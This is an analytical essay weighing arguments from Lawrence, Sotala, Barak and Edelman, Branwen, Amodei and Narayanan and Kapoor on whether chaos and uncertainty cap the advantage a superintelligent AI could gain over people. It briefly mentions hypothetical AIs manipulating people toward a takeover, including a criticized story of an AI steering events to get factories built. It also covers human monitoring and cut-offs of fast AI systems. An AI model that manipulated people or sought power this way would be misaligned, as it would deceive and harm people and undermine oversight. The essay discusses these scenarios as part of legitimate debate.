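In *machine learning futures 6* (2016), a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence compares intelligence with precision in engineering. People used tools to make better tools until machines could cut metal more precisely than anyone could by hand, but no machine will cut it with infinite precision. Lawrence concludes that uncertainty must limit intelligence in a similar way, because good decisions depend on predictions. The world is too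 complex to simulate exactly, so every forecaster has to simplify it. The resulting errors accumulate as the forecast gets longer, and reducing them takes exponentially more computation.

This argument doesn't show that the ceiling is low. Lawrence tends to agree with Bostrom that the ceiling is far above human ability, and notes that machines already predict the weather much better than people do. He mainly objects that Bostrom's imagined machines act too confidently, when an intelligent agent would often hold back because it couldn't tell what would happen.

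Sotala (2016) argues in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that even if prediction has a limit, people may be far from it. The width of the birth canal, the brain's need for energy and the speed of nerve signals all restrict human intelligence, and it would be a coincidence if extra intelligence stopped being useful at exactly the level they allow.

Sotala's best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, where superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. At least some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts, and they had many questions to answer. If the resources needed had doubled with every 20 days of lead time, predicting 200 days further ahead would have taken about a thousand times as much. The other participants were therefore probably far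 from any limit set by computation. But the comparison covers less than a year, so it doesn't show how much room for improvement there is at longer lead times.

The room for improvement also varies by task. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) places chess between tic-tac-toe, which leaves no room, and pinball, which leaves little. Machines overtook people at chess long ago.

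Even in pinball, a limit that applies to everyone still lets some agents predict further than others within it. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) allows that a superintelligence with sharper cameras or a more exact board might predict better than people after eight bounces, which is within his 12-bounce limit. If error grows by the same factor of five per bounce, a person who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, so a player at Heninger's limit could predict four times as many.

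AI Impacts reports that chaos in networks of neurons typically magnifies errors within a second, so even an extremely accurate copy of someone's brain would soon stop behaving as that person does. If so, a machine couldn't manipulate someone by rehearsing the conversation on a copy. It might still predict people's general tendencies. Sotala cites a study in which a computer model used people's Facebook "likes" to judge their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends did.

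### Long plans

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman apply the argument to leadership in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022). They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science, but to gain much less from its intelligence when it sets a company's or a country's strategy for years ahead. A sophisticated model can forecast much better than a simple rule of thumb at short lead times, but no better far enough ahead, and people can learn the rule too.

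Barak and Edelman's evidence includes the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests. Doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.85 for chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees and 0.6 for mayors. Yet those chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scorers if leadership depended mainly on the skills these tests measure.

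AI Impacts also suggests another explanation: companies accept somewhat lower scores in exchange for other qualities, such as charisma. It adds that finding good rules of thumb for an unpredictable system is itself hard. Intelligence may help less in such a system, but the argument doesn't show that it adds almost nothing.

The Swedish figures also contain some evidence for the opposite conclusion. Chief executives of companies with 10 to 24 employees scored 0.4 standard deviations above average, those at companies with 25 to 249 employees scored 0.6, and those at larger companies scored 0.85. Barak and Edelman count planning for more people as a longer-range task, so among chief executives, scores rise with the range of the job. Neither pattern is strong evidence, because the scores show who gets a job, not how much better a smarter person would do it.

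Barak and Edelman also argued that it would be hard to train AI to pursue distant goals. If each step has a 10% chance of being a dead end, only about one attempt in 200 gets through 50 steps, so the system rarely receives a reward to learn from. AI systems have since learned to complete software tasks that take a person a week. But Barak and Edelman call such goals short-term, because someone can usually check the finished software.

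A reader of their essay objected that scientists make long plans too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem in geometry, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. A project can take decades without requiring anyone to predict a chaotic system, so its length alone doesn't determine how much intelligence helps.

Chaos rules out some plans that people imagine for a superintelligence. In one story that AI Impacts criticizes, an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, which starts a chain of events that ends with the AI's factories being built. No agent could predict every link in that chain. Sotala agrees that a plan covering every possibility is impossible, but doubts that an AI would need one. Experts at most games can't work out a winning strategy from the first move either, but they still beat novices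 by responding better to whatever happens.

### Hard problems with easier versions

Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* sets out a version of the argument based on computation instead of chaos. In this version, the tasks that matter are so hard that even the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals can. Solving these larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards, which make little difference in the long run. The conclusion depends on every step, and Branwen disputes them all.

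An agent can often avoid the hard version of a task. Naam had used protein folding to illustrate problems where the computation needed grows exponentially. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, learned from known examples to predict the shapes of proteins without simulating every atom. An agent can also change the situation, as when a warehouse owner puts markings on the floor so that robots don't need to see as well as people. Intelligence agencies often read encrypted messages without breaking the code, by stealing the key or tampering with a computer while it is being shipped.

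Branwen also argues that small differences in performance can have large consequences. If a shipping company earns a profit of 3% of revenue, a better route planner that saves 1.5% of revenue raises the profit by half.

A human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, but Sotala notes that it is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Branwen thinks each added neuron probably brought less benefit than the one before, yet people came to dominate the planet. Chimpanzees and people live with the same unpredictable weather, so a shared limit on forecasting evidently didn't stop people from gaining an advantage over chimpanzees.

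People's advantage over chimpanzees comes partly from knowledge passed down to them, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that a smarter AI would gain a similar advantage over people. Barak and Edelman argue that language, printing and the internet explain more of human success than individual intelligence does. On their account, an AI would not surpass people by as much as people surpassed chimpanzees, because AI and people could use the same accumulated knowledge.

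In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that even an incredibly powerful AI could generally predict a chaotic system "only marginally further ahead" than today's people and computers can. He listed this among several limits on the value of intelligence, along with missing data, slow experiments, laws and customs, and physics. But he called it implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little.

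Amodei's main example is biology. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast. His estimate is a guess, but noticing a new use for a known mechanism doesn't require forecasting a chaotic system.

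### From a longer forecast to a larger advantage

In *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, Guinn grants that even a small lead can be decisive. A machine that predicts the stock market five seconds further ahead than its rivals can dominate trading, and clients will prefer an accountant who finds 3% better tax savings.

An example shows how much a small lead can be worth. Suppose a person and a machine each start with $100 and bet at even odds on whether a price will rise the next day, staking 2% of their money each time. The person is right 52% of the time and the machine 55%. If the results of the bets are independent, the typical (median) outcomes are as follows.

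| Bets | Person's money | Machine's money | Chance that the machine is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $106 | $120 | 64% |
| 1,000 | $182 | $605 | 91% |
| 5,000 | $2,009 | $811,000 | 99.9% |

The machine ends up about 400 times as rich as the person, although both forecast only one day ahead. The Met Office's temperature forecasts lose about 4.5 percentage points of accuracy with each extra day. If price forecasts lost accuracy at the same rate, the machine's three-point lead in accuracy would be equivalent to seeing about 16 hours further ahead, so an agent can gain a large advantage over a person from a small increase in foresight.

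The size of the result depends on reinvesting the winnings. If both players staked a fixed dollar each time, the machine would be only about $60 ahead after 1,000 bets. In real markets, other traders would also copy the winner or refuse to bet against it. Someone who makes a single large decision, such as where to build an airport, gets little from a three-point lead.

Branwen gives a similar example from chess. By the rating formula, the program Komodo would be expected to score about 94% in a game against Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, at his peak. If no games were drawn, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

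However, a smarter agent has no advantage to compound when nobody can forecast better than the long-run average. Suppose a person and a machine both insure weddings against rain two months in advance. It rains on 30% of the dates, and nothing anyone can measure today changes those odds. A policy that pays $1,000 will cost either insurer $300 on average. Even a billion times more computing power wouldn't help the machine pick out the wet days, and neither would selling a million policies.

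Guinn cites research that puts the limit for local weather forecasts at 15 or 16 days, however intelligent the forecaster. The machine might therefore gain an advantage about two weeks before the wedding, if it could still change its prices. Before then, the argument that a smarter agent gains little is correct for this business.

The value of extra lead time also depends on how long people need to act. If evacuating a city takes three days, extending a reliable storm warning from two and a half days to three may save many lives, while extending it from ten days to ten and a half will probably save very few. We therefore can't calculate an agent's advantage from its forecast range alone.

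### A prediction about accuracy

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more testable claim, about accuracy rather than range. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They were especially confident that it would not outperform teams of people using simple automated tools. They argued that much of the error in such forecasts is irreducible because it comes from chance in the events themselves, and that people are already close to the minimum possible error.

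The results so far are barely consistent with the prediction, because the best bots on Metaculus have gone from far behind the professional forecasters to a statistical tie with them in little more than a year. Metaculus's questions aren't limited to geopolitics, so they are only a rough test of the prediction.

We would expect a tie if people were already near the limit, but also if steadily improving machines happened to be passing the human level. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the gap should stay close to zero as the machines improve, but if it keeps moving in the machines' favour, people weren't as close to the limit as the two thought. Given the speed of the recent change, it seems more likely to me than it would have in 2025 that the machines will pull ahead, but one tied season isn't enough to tell.

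Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their prediction is hard to make precise. They don't know how much to allow for familiar human weaknesses such as poor calibration, which means being right more or less often than one's stated probabilities imply. A machine that outperformed people only by being better calibrated might not count as meaningfully better under their prediction, but someone who used its probabilities to make thousands of bets could still earn far more than someone who relied on human forecasts.

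The minimum error also depends on what forecasters know. Sotala points out that weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork and intuition until meteorologists developed a modern theory of the atmosphere. Much of the error that had looked like chance came from ignorance. Ignorance could also explain much of the error in forecasting some political events, though nobody has shown how many.

### Four kinds of advantage

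A forecaster can outdo people by predicting further ahead, being more accurate over the same time span, covering more questions or reacting faster. The table shows what a thousand times the computing power might add to each of these advantages.

| Advantage | Effect of a thousand times the computing power |
|---|---|
| Seeing further | About ten more doubling intervals of lead time, if the cost grows exponentially |
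| More accuracy at the same distance | A gain that shrinks as forecasts approach the limit of the available information |
| Covering more questions | About a thousand times as many questions |
| Reacting faster | Up to a thousand times less time spent thinking, but the same time spent waiting for the world |

The arguments from chaos, including Lawrence's and Heninger's and a remark by Amodei, mainly imply a limit on how far ahead an agent can predict. Barak and Edelman's argument also implies a limit on accuracy at long lead times, while Guinn's chess experiment and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction concern accuracy on a given task. None of them shows that a machine couldn't cover many more questions than people.

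An agent that can forecast many more questions than people could gain a very large advantage. At 50 cents per forecast, near the top of the range for today's AI agents, a million forecasts cost $500,000. A person who spent half an hour on each would need about 250 working years. An agent that covers more questions can also be more selective. If one market in a thousand is badly mispriced, a person who checks 200 will probably find none, while an agent that checks 100,000 will find about a hundred. Another reader similarly objected to Barak and Edelman that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that works much better than people's.

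Thinking faster helps less when the work depends on slow physical processes. Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, but cells in a laboratory would still grow at the same rate. If a project needs nine months of experiments and three months of thought, thinking a hundred times faster shortens it from twelve months to just over nine. Shortening it further would require fewer or better experiments. In trading or computer security, where little depends on slow physical processes, almost all of the extra speed may be useful.

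People could gain some of these advantages by using AI themselves. Barak and Edelman therefore think the fair comparison is between an AI with long-term goals and people assisted by AI systems that do short tasks. They imagine a company run entirely by AI competing with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers. Both companies can analyse a million markets, so the first company's only advantage is whatever its AI chief executive does better than the human one.

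Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about speed, noting that people already build automatic systems for the fast parts of running a nuclear reactor while keeping control of the whole. This works less well if a person has to approve every action. A competitor that acts once a second can act 600 times during a ten-minute approval. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people in that position either to approve everything without checking or to lose to less careful rivals. They prefer to let such systems act on their own, with people monitoring them and automatic cut-offs that stop them when they cross a set limit.
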